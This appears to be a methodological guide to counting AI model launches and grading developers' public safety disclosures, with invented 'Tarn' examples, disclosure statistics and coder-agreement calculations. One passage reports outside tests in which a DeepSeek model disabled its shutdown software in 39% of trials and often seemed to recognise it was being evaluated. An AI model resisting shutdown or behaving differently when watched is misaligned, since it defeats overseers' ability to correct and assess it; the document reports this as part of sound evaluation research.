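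Researchers have also tried to separate important products from trivial ones by share price. An earlier version of *New Products* (Mukherjee, Thornquist and Žaldokas, 2021) kept only announcements followed by a rise in the firm's share price relative to the market, which cut 79,444 announcements to 40,099. Since the average reaction was close to zero, some products may have passed only because their firms' shares happened to do well for a couple of days. The method also leaves out private firms, which have no share price. It would have excluded OpenAI, one of the most important developers, which Lundy still described as "Pre-IPO" in the summer of 2026.

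Newer projects use language models for this work. *Product Innovation, Market Sentiment, and Resource Allocation*, for instance, uses them to build a dataset of new products. A language model can follow written instructions without thousands of labelled examples, so researchers spend much less on labelling. They still need a hand-labelled test set, and the model's answers may draw on its training data instead of the text. For example, its answer about whether a 2023 article describes a major launch may reflect how famous the launched model later became. Requiring a supporting quotation from the text for every answer makes this easier to catch.

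### Press releases written by language models

Language models now write some of the texts that classifiers process. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their method attributed 2–3% of the text to language models, which they treat as false positives. By September 2024, the share was 23.8% on the wire service Newswire and about 16% on PRNewswire. In the science and technology category, it was just under 17% by the end of 2023.

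These figures are shares of text, so 24% could mean that language models wrote about a quarter of the press releases outright, or about a quarter of the sentences in every one. The method estimates the share across a large collection and does not identify which press releases are AI-written, so nobody can use it to remove them.

The estimates seem fairly reliable for that period. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports an error below 3.3% on mixtures of human and AI-written press releases where the true share was known. Growth in the estimated share levelled off from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies may have begun adopting the tools more slowly, or that newer models' writing has become harder to detect. If the second explanation is right, the true share in 2024 was higher than estimated, and it may well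 have grown since.

A launch classifier trained on older text might suffer from this, though direct evidence is lacking. The closest evidence comes from tests of AI-writing detectors. Liang tested several detectors on academic text and found their estimates far off. Two gave nearly the same estimate regardless of the true share of AI-written sentences. This may be because their developers trained them on general web text, which reads differently from academic papers.

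Word choice has shifted. In reviews for a 2024 machine learning conference, the word "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. A classifier that relies on wording will flag too many routine updates, and so lose precision, if language models describe them in the language of major launches. It will also lose recall if the models replace the stock phrases that companies used to open a launch announcement.

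The practical response is to test the classifier separately on texts from before and after November 2022, and to label some new texts every year. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their network on articles published no later than 2015, so it would need this check before anyone used it on AI launches. It would probably fail, partly because a company launching a "new model" in 2015 was usually selling a car.

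### Extracting details and merging reports

For each text that passes, the script records the developer, the model's name, the release date and the level of access, along with the sentence that supports each entry. The usual dating mistake is to record the article's publication date instead of the model's release date. This mistake produces a run of releases dated one day after the developer's own post.

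The right date for a launch depends on the kind of access it offered. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* dates IBM's Granite 4.0 by its general availability, on 2 October 2025, but gives QwQ-32B-Preview its own row as a preview. Both choices are reasonable for a study of share prices, which depends on the day investors heard the news. Anyone reusing the paper's calendar to measure the time between releases would be mixing preview dates with general-availability dates.

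The next step is to merge all the reports of one launch. Suppose Tarn launches Tarn-3 in September and the search returns 37 texts.

| Date | Text | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | Tarn's blog: Tarn-3 is coming this month | Record as an announcement, without a release |
| 15 September | Tarn's press release: Tarn-3 is available today | Create one release |
| 15 September | The same press release on 30 news sites | Merge |
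| 16 September | A Japanese newspaper reports the launch | Merge and keep 15 September |
| 17 September | A cloud company now offers Tarn-3 | Merge and add a route of access |
| 22 September | Tarn's blog: Tarn-3 gains a memory feature | Reject |
| 29 September | Tarn's changelog: "tarn-3-0929" replaces "tarn-3-0915" | A second release only if the codebook counts dated versions |
| 6 October | Tarn's changelog: Tarn-3 is now called Tarn Pro | Merge and record the new name |

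The 37 texts describe one release, or two if dated versions count. The 30 copies are the easiest to handle, because a program can group texts that share long runs of words. This works less well if news sites have a language model rewrite the press release. A program can match rewritten reports better by comparing the extracted details and treating two reports as one candidate if they give the same developer, the same model name and dates within about a week of each other.

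When matching model names, the script should ignore differences in spacing and hyphens, so that "Tarn 3" and "Tarn-3" match, but it shouldn't drop words such as "Mini", which may indicate a separate model. A hand-kept list of former names lets the script match renamed models. A missed rename shows up as a "new" model with exactly the same price, size and test results as an old one.

Developers change names too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists Grok-3 under xAI, while Lundy tracks the company as SpaceXAI. A script that groups releases by developer name would split the company's record in two, making it look as if one developer had stopped releasing models just as another began.

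Failing to merge articles about the same launch usually inflates the counts of famous companies, since their launches get the most coverage. If the number of launches per developer rises almost in step with the number of articles, the script is probably counting articles rather than launches. Merging too much shows up as a single release with two prices or two sizes.

### Correcting the count

After merging, a person should check the flagged launches by hand. Suppose the script has flagged 200 launches and the check finds that 170 are real. Precision is 170 out of 200, or 0.85. Suppose also that a separate test puts recall at 0.70. The 170 real launches are then 70% of all the launches in the collected texts, so the corrected count is

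200 × 0.85 / 0.70 ≈ 243.

| | Launch | Not a launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 170 | 30 |
| Not flagged | About 73 | Everything else |

Dividing by recall without first multiplying by precision would give 286, because the count would still include the 30 false alarms and the division would inflate them.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. One way is to take launches from a source that played no part in the flagging, confirm that each appears somewhere in the collected texts, and count how many the script found. If it found 35 out of 50, recall is 0.70, but with such a small test the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.81. The corrected count could then be from about 210 to 302, and publishing that range is more honest than publishing 243 alone. The test launches should include obscure ones, since a list of famous models will make recall look better than it is.

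The test has to measure recall by launch rather than by text. If the script has a 70% chance of catching any one text, and a launch appears in three independently written texts, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If every launch had three such texts, the corrected count would be about 175, and using the text-level recall of 0.70 would give a count 68 too high. Copies of one press release don't raise the chance of catching a launch as much, because a script that misses one copy will probably miss them all.

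Precision changes in the other direction, falling when reports of the same launch are merged. If 1,000 flagged texts include 930 reports of 170 real launches and 70 unrelated false alarms, precision for texts is 93%. Merging leaves 240 items, of which 170 are real, so precision for launches is only 71%. Mukherjee and colleagues measured precision (93%) and recall (86%) on articles, so putting those figures directly into the formula would not properly correct their total of 79,444 distinct announcements.

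A single recall figure can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 140 of the 170 real launches came from English texts, where recall is 0.80, and 30 from Chinese texts, where it is 0.45. The corrected counts are 175 and 67, for a total of 242. That total is almost the same as before, but the share from Chinese texts rises from 18% to 28%. Recall also needs to be estimated separately for each year. If AI-written press releases have lowered recall since 2022, using one figure for every year will understate recent growth in launches.

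Even after these corrections, 243 is an estimate of the launches mentioned in the collected texts, and the actual number may be higher.

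## Recording what each announcement says about safety

Once the launches are in a table, the next step is to record what each developer made public about the model's safety. Grading each statement on a scale works better than a yes-or-no column, which would treat "safety is our priority" the same as forty pages of hacking tests. A scale also lets readers see what cutoff a count uses and apply a different one if they disagree.

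### A scale of safety statements

The scale below runs from no mention of safety to a result that an outside body has checked. Its examples and figures are invented, including JailTest (a set of 500 harmful requests) and the Ostrel Institute. The last column shows how many of 100 invented releases have a statement at that level or higher.

| Level | What the text contains | Example sentence | Releases at this level or higher |
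| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing about safety | "Tarn-4 is our fastest model yet." | 100 |
| 1 | The word "safety" | "We built Tarn-4 with safety in mind." | 80 |
| 2 | A general claim of testing | "We tested Tarn-4 for safety before launch." | 55 |
| 3 | A named test | "Our safety tests of Tarn-4 included JailTest." | 33 |
| 4 | A result for the named model | "Tarn-4 refused 94% of the requests in JailTest." | 21 |
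| 5 | A result with enough method to judge it | "With its filters off, Tarn-4 refused 94% of JailTest's 500 requests, at one attempt each. Two people graded every reply." | 9 |
| 6 | A result checked by an outside body | "The Ostrel Institute repeated our JailTest run and got 92%." | 2 |

From these 100 releases, a journalist could accurately report either that 80% of launches addressed safety or that 2% had independently checked results. If a count can have only one headline figure, level 4 is probably the best cut-off, because it is the lowest level at which somebody could rerun the test and show that the developer was wrong. A statement like "we tested Tarn-4 for safety" is too vague to check this way. The full distribution takes up only a few lines, so there is little reason to omit it.

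The cut-off can matter just as much in real data. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision identified the material changes. The accounts failed to identify 30% of the changes if a vague mention counted as identifying one, and 64% if it didn't. Zhu published both figures and the rule that separates them.

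Level 5 is separate from level 4 because small details of a test can decide the result. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* covers 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. A developer could truthfully publish either number alone, and the two would give readers opposite impressions.

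To reach level 5, a text should at least give the version tested, the number of trials, the instructions and safeguards in place, and how the answers were graded. The codebook should list these items, because coders will interpret "adequate method" differently.

### Rules for awkward cases

Fangcun's tests are a good example of outside scrutiny. The group said it had no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, and warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being evaluated. Because DeepSeek didn't publish these results, they belong in a count of models with public safety results but not in one of developer disclosures. The codebook therefore needs a column for who published each result.

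Test dates also need care. Fangcun ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but the model came out on 17 October. The group may have spent the days before the release testing older DeepSeek models, which it used for comparison. A coder who copied the first date would record a pre-release test of the new model that may not have happened.

With outside checks, too, an announcement can seem to meet a higher level of the scale without meeting a lower one. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme in which Chinese companies register their models for assessment by CAICT, a government research institute, which then issues certificates and publicises results. Suppose Tarn takes part in a similar scheme and announces only that it passed. The announcement seems to meet level 6 because an outside body has checked the model, but it doesn't meet level 4 because it contains no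 result.

The simplest fix is to have coders answer a separate yes-or-no question for each level. An announcement's level is the highest one for which that answer and all lower answers are yes. Tarn's certificate gets a separate flag. For level 1, coders should accept obvious equivalents of "safety". Otherwise, a post with detailed results on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) could score zero because it never used the word.

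Company-wide statements can inflate the grades of individual releases. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has a general document on its models and training, which states that the company carries out safety evaluations and attack tests. If coders credit that statement to every DeepSeek release, they all rise to level 2. Yet Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that V3.2's system card did not mention any safety tests before deployment. It makes more sense to record the general statement once, for the company, and grade V3.2 on the documents about V3.2.

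The same caution applies to models in the same family. If Tarn publishes a result for Tarn-4 and then releases Tarn-4 Mini without one, the entry for Mini should not include Tarn-4's 94%, because smaller models can behave differently from the larger ones they are derived from.

Dated copies of web pages are as useful here as in the search for launches. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a public list of software vulnerabilities that the Chinese developer Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 had identified. Z.ai later removed the list from its website, where it now promises to publish future findings through state databases. Two coders who visited the site a few months apart could disagree about what Z.ai had disclosed without either making a mistake.

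### What companies mean by "safety"

Counting the word "safety" would be misleading, though much quicker than recording what each announcement says about it. In the invented table, 80 of the 100 launch texts use the word or an equivalent, but only 21 contain a result, so a keyword search for results would have a precision of about 26%.

The larger difficulty is that "safety" covers many subjects. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 safety-related documents from three companies that make general-purpose chatbots. It treats safety as a contested idea whose meaning depends on context and on who has the power to define it. The documents include internal committees, selective calls for regulation, continuous monitoring, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and staged product releases. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments,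 and left it unclear who was accountable. The paper also mentions an OpenAI blueprint for teaching teenagers about AI, which presents literacy as a key part of safety.

De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language creates authority, and they are openly critical of the companies. Their method doesn't produce a percentage for each meaning of "safety", and readers more sympathetic to the industry might interpret some passages differently. For counting, the milder finding that "safety" has several meanings is enough. A post about lessons for teenagers and a post about biological weapons can both be "safety" posts, so a combined count has no clear meaning.

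The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which is why ChinAI translates it as "Safety/Security". A search for it will also return posts about data protection and network defence. The official meaning includes political content too. According to Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26*, a substantial part of the tests that China's internet regulator sets for AI models checks whether they conform to the Communist Party's definitions of safety.

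The announcement of DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei and Zhejiang University built from DeepSeek's R1, uses "safety" in several of these senses. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that the model blocks nearly 100% of 14 common threats and resists over 40% of jailbreak attempts. The announcement reaches level 4 because these are results for a named model. But the developers set out to prevent "politically sensitive content" as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime, so a researcher studying compliance with Chinese content rules would want to count the announcement, while one studying catastrophic risk would not.

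The table needs a column for subject beside the column for level. The subjects might be harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, political content, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and a release can have more than one. The list should also have an "other" category, and if many entries fall into it, the list is missing a subject.

### SemiAnalysis's review of Chinese releases

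The largest recent count of this kind comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. In autumn 2026 it reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It found a safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%.

SemiAnalysis set its threshold for counting a disclosure at about level 4. The Indian Express reports that the firm required specific results for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not accept general claims that a developer had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. Arab48 adds that a substantive conclusion could count even without a number, and that SemiAnalysis looked in model cards, launch notes and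 technical reports.

*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, gives further details. Results for sixteen of the releases came only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

| Group | Releases | Share of 857 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched result, after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Matched result, timing not accounted for | 6 | 0.7% |
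| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not accounted for | 13 | 1.5% |

SemiAnalysis may not have been able to date the six results in the third row. If all six appeared by launch day, the launch-day share would be 15 out of 857, or 1.8%, instead of 1.1%.

The last 13 are harder to explain. General claims didn't count as disclosures, so releases with only a claim should be among the 813. The most likely explanation, which is a guess based on the definitions, is that the 13 had actual results that SemiAnalysis couldn't tie to one version, such as a single figure for a whole family. The overall finding would change little even if all 13 counted as matched, since the total would be 44, or 5.1%.

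More importantly, SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to the other sizes and versions in its family. This is the right rule for judging individual models, but it gives a company that tests only its flagship and releases seven smaller versions alongside it a disclosure rate of one in eight.

Counting families instead of releases could triple the percentage that have a result, even with the same documents. If the 857 releases came in families of three, there would be about 286 families. If the 31 results all belonged to different families, about 11% of families would have at least one result, compared with 3.6% of releases. If the results instead covered every member of about ten families, the share of families would also be about 3.6%.

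The denominator also depends on whether research models are counted. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models. If all 31 results belonged to product models, the disclosure rate for product models would be 4.2%, so excluding research models would change the rate little. Arab48 also reports that SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking, because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

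The published results were often narrow. Antipov reports that, of the nine releases with results by launch day, only four had documents describing how safely the model behaved, and only three had documents covering its potential for cyberattacks or biological harm. At least two of the nine covered neither. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, although GLM-5.3 came closest to an assessment of dangerous capabilities.

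Antipov calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap because 93% of them had no published results, but the figure for the whole sample was slightly worse, at 94.9%. These percentages don't show that developers of reasoning models disclose less. The gap may still be the most worrying one if reasoning models are the most capable.

Results also had less time to appear for recent releases. If SemiAnalysis stopped looking on 15 September, any model released after 4 August had less than the median delay of 42 days. Repeating the review a year later could find more results for the same 857 releases. The launch-day share shouldn't change in this way, so it is better for comparing years.

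None of these figures measures how much testing companies do. Baptista writes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a Reuters story in French translation, that the report assesses public disclosure and that companies may have tested their models privately. Colville writes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, which implies that at least some tests exist. The number of tests has to be estimated, and a low disclosure rate isn't enough to determine it.

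Some headlines kept to this better than others. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) is accurate. Antipov's headline adds the claim that China threw out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which SemiAnalysis's count cannot support. His article does correctly note that missing results don't prove that no tests were run.

The review had no comparable figure for American developers either. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some major launches. Comparing those with the 3.6% would be misleading, because that figure also covers research models and small variants. A fair comparison would apply SemiAnalysis's rule to every release by the American companies, and GovAI's list of 375 releases from four of them would be a reasonable place to start.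 The American share might well be higher than 3.6%, but it would probably be much lower than a reader of system cards would expect.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people should grade the same texts without seeing each other's answers before anyone relies on these codes. This double coding mainly tests the codebook. If two careful people often disagree about whether a text reaches level 4, the rule for level 4 needs rewriting.

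Simple agreement is a poor measure when most answers are the same. Suppose two coders read 100 announcements and decide whether each contains a result for the named model. Each coder answers yes 12 times. They both answer yes for 8 announcements and both answer no for 84, which is 92% agreement. A coder who answered no every time, without reading the announcements, would still agree with either of them 88% of the time.

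Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the example, the two coders produced 200 answers between them, 24 yes and 176 no. Two answers drawn at random from those 200 would differ with probability

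(2 × 24 × 176) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.212.

The observed disagreement is 0.08, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.212, or about 0.62. By a common convention, researchers rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.80. These coders agreed on 92% of the texts, but their alpha is below both thresholds. By the same calculation, the students who labelled product launches for Mukherjee and colleagues would have an alpha of about 0.44.

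Ordinal alpha is more suitable for the full scale from 0 to 6, because it treats a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 as milder than one between levels 1 and 5. Alpha is also worth calculating separately for each cut-off and each subject, since agreement on texts that never mention safety, where coders always agree, can make an overall figure look high.

### Using language models as coders

Zhu summarises two studies from 2023 that tested language models for this kind of work. Gilardi and colleagues found that a model given no examples could match trained annotators' labels more often than crowd workers did. Pangakis and colleagues found that accuracy varied by task, and concluded that researchers must check a model against human labels for each thing they want to measure. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2023 accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. Pangakis and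 colleagues' advice still holds, because a new codebook contains distinctions that nobody has tested a model on.

In a recent example of the method, Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models to code 710 commitments in safety frameworks. The model worked only from a written codebook, the documents and a list of candidate sentences, and had to quote the text behind each decision. Zhu checked 2,130 quoted fields against the original documents, which would catch invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones.

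Zhu then ran the coding three more times with the same model and instructions. Agreement between the runs depended on the question.

| Question | Alpha between runs |
| --- | --- |
| Did the commitment change materially? | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Did it get stronger, get weaker, disappear or stay the same? | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Did the company announce the change? (all rows) | 0.86 |
| Did the company announce the change? (only rows where the choice arises) | 0.76 to 0.80 |

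The last two rows concern the same question. Alpha is higher for all 710 commitments because that set includes commitments where there was nothing to decide. The lower figure is the relevant one for the study's main finding, and Zhu deserves credit for reporting both.

These alphas measure consistency, not accuracy. If a model misapplies a rule, it will probably do so the same way in all three runs, and alpha will be high. Only Zhu, who wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis about the results, checked the codes by hand. Zhu reviewed 244 rows one by one, including those that seemed most doubtful, and changed 56 of the codes for whether a company had announced a change. Of those, 46 moved into "partially announced", a category Zhu added after the model's first pass, so most of the corrections reflect a change in the codebook rather than errors by the model. It would have been better to test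 the codebook on a small sample first.

Zhu checked 45 of the other 466 rows and changed one. That is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

A count of safety disclosures can avoid most of these doubts with a few hundred human labels. As in the test set for launches, two people label each text and a third resolves disagreements, all before anyone looks at the model's answers. The sample should exclude any text used to write the instructions. Because results are rare, it should also include extra texts that seem likely to contain one. Otherwise, it will have too few results to measure how many the model misses.

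Suppose Tarn's observers label 300 announcements in this way, and 60 turn out to contain a result at level 4 or higher. The model flags 54 of those 60, along with 12 of the 240 that contain no result. Two figures summarise its performance:

- sensitivity, the share of texts with a result that the model flags, is 54/60, or 0.90 (this is the same thing as recall);
- specificity, the share of texts without a result that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 228/240, or 0.95.

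### Correcting for misclassification

Those two figures are enough to correct the final percentage. Call the true share of announcements with a result *t*. The model flags a share *t* × sensitivity correctly. It also wrongly flags some of the remaining announcements, a share equal to (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). The observed share is the sum:

observed share = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

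Collecting the terms in *t* gives

observed share = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for *t* gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the model now codes 1,000 new announcements and flags 100 of them, so the observed share is 10%. The true share is

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%.

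About 59 of the 1,000 announcements therefore contain a result. The model correctly flagged 53 of them and wrongly flagged 47 others, so its total of 100 is about 70% too high. The overcount is this large even though the model is right at least 90% of the time on both kinds of text, because far more announcements lack a result than contain one.

The correction for launches, which multiplied the flagged total by precision and divided by recall, would give the same answer with the correct precision of 53%. But precision in the labelled sample is 54 out of 66, or 82%, because the observers deliberately filled the sample with likely results. Using 82% would give a share of 9.1%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common results are in the sample, so they carry over better to new texts, provided the new texts are about as difficult to code.

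With 12 errors in 240 texts, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 0.915 to 0.971, which puts the corrected share between about 2% and 8%. Uncertainty about sensitivity would widen the range for the share a little. If the formula gives a negative share, the model flagged fewer texts than its estimated false positive rate alone would produce, so the labelled sample probably doesn't resemble the texts in the count.

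Rare disclosures cause the same problem as rare launches, because false flags can outnumber real results. In a review like SemiAnalysis's, with 31 real results among 857 releases, this model would find about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 41 other releases. After a person reads all 69 flagged releases and removes the false ones, only the misses still need correcting. Dividing 28 by the model's sensitivity of 0.90 brings the estimate back to about 31.

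## Checking announcements against developers' own safety documents

Launch posts are short and promotional, so the next step is to check them against the developer's longer safety documents. A post may claim a safeguard that no document describes, or omit tests that take up half the system card.

### One row per release

The check uses the list of releases with four added columns: the announcement, the system card, the safety framework in force on release day, and any outside evaluation. Each entry needs a saved copy of the document and the date it became public. The entries below are invented, for a search that ended on 30 June.

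| Release | Announcement | System card | Framework in force | Outside evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn-5, 3 March | 3 March, copy A1 | 3 March, copy C1 | Version 1, 8 January, copy F1 | Ostrel Institute, 3 March, copy E1 |
| Tarn-5 Mini, 14 April | 14 April, copy A2 | None found | Version 1, 8 January, copy F1 | None found |
| Tarn-5 Pro, 12 May | 12 May, copy A3 | 9 June, copy C3 | Version 2, 11 May, copy F2 | Ostrel Institute, 20 June, copy E3 |

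"None found" is safer than "none", because the developer may publish a card later or may have put it somewhere the search didn't cover. If the developer covers Tarn-5 Mini in two paragraphs of Tarn-5's card, that deserves a note in the cell rather than full credit.

The date printed on a PDF may be the day somebody finished writing it rather than the day the developer published it. If the developer gives no publication date, the Internet Archive's earliest copy at least shows that the document was public by then.

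The framework column has to show the version in force on each model's release date, because companies revise these documents. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. Anyone who checked GPT-4.1 against the framework on OpenAI's website a month later would have judged the model by promises OpenAI made after releasing it.

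xAI's Grok 4 is a more serious example. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The model came out in July 2025. xAI published the final framework in August, without those thresholds, so a researcher who looked only at the final version would find nothing for Grok 4 to have exceeded.

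Saved copies matter because a version number doesn't always identify a single text. For the study of framework revisions described below, Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and recorded each file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. Nine times, a developer had replaced a file with a changed one under the same web address or version label. Two of these replacements were material. Zhu also knew of three versions that could no longer be retrieved.

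Once the documents are in place, the researcher lists each safety measure they mention and compares the entries.

| Measure | Announcement | System card | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn-5's filter for weapons questions | Mentioned | Absent | Announced but undocumented |
| Tarn-5's tests for deception | Absent | Results given | Documented but unannounced |
| Tarn-5 Pro's hacking tests | Mentioned | Results given 28 days later | Documented late |

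A measure that is announced but not documented should stay low on the scale of safety statements, because nobody outside the company can check it. The announcement may still be true, since Tarn may have feared that describing the filter would help people get round it.

A count of launch posts will miss safety measures that a developer documents but doesn't announce. Counters can avoid this by grading the announcement and the system card separately and publishing both totals. The difference between the totals shows how far off a count based on announcements alone would be.

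### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

Whether that is a good answer depends on how one defines a frontier model. Epoch AI places GPT-4.1 above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a count starting at that threshold would include it and record a missing card. The White House promise of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. OpenAI already offered stronger reasoning models by April 2025, so it probably didn't break that promise.

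Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. Before publishing the card, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google made the model generally available on 17 June.

The card was therefore 22 days late measured from first public use, and 62 days early measured from general availability. First public use seems the better starting point, since people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Still, Google published sooner than it had said it would, and a fair table would include a column for that.

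Grok 4 is a clearer case than either because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "frontier". Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released the model without a model card, even though the company's own framework promised to share evaluation results.

Sometimes a developer publishes one kind of document but not another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. A table with a single yes-or-no column for "safety report" would not record that difference.

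A developer's later safety documents can also disclose less than its earlier ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage rules, including through warnings and suspensions. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the system card for o3. A table that recorded only whether each model had a card would show no change.

### What the documents contain

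One way to compare the contents is to look for tests that several developers share. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reported results on nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. Most of the cells in its table are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. But almost all the developers reported results on popular capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

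An empty cell means that Stanford HAI found no reported result on that benchmark. It acknowledges that developers run their own safety tests, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. A model's whole column could be blank even if its system card included forty pages of in-house hacking tests. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much each developer disclosed, though it is a good guide to whether readers can compare models on safety.

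The choice of benchmarks also matters. The nine benchmarks include BBQ, which measures social bias, and SimpleQA, which measures factual accuracy. A study of catastrophic risk would drop both and keep tests such as WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons.

Reviewers can also check whether a card explains its tests well enough for readers to judge them. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for such explanations called STREAM, which starts with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the result compares with a baseline such as human experts. Checking model reports against STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well with a thorough account of alarming results.

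The Foundation Model Transparency Index is much broader. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, range from training data to whistleblower protection. Only ten concern the model's risks and the measures against them, so the total score mostly reflects other kinds of openness.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in 2025, each on one flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

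Two people scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. Krippendorff's alpha was roughly 0.75, respectable but slightly below the usual standard of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements by discussion and let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The individual indicators are more useful than the total for counting safety disclosures. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google was not among them, possibly in part because the model card for Gemini 2.5, its flagship in the index, was late. Only IBM released enough code and detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

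### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (many accounts say 40). Stanford HAI summarised this as AI companies becoming less transparent. Most of the companies in both editions did become less transparent, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates the decline.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine were unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

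The two editions also covered different companies, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, with nine in both. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points. The five that left must have averaged a little over 60, judging by the published totals. This change would have lowered the average even if the other nine had kept their scores.

The published scores allow a rough comparison of the companies that appear in both editions. The table omits the ninth such company, AI21 Labs, because Wan and colleagues say only that its score fell slightly.

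| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 40.7 |
| Eight companies in both editions | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| The six of those eight that wrote their own reports both times | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The fall shrinks from 17 points to about six when the same companies are compared in both years. The third row excludes Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025. The change matters because companies can disclose new information in their reports, while researchers can only find what is already public. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18.

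The third row shows little overall change because rises and falls at individual companies almost cancelled out. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by six and Amazon by two. Without IBM, the average change was a fall of seven points.

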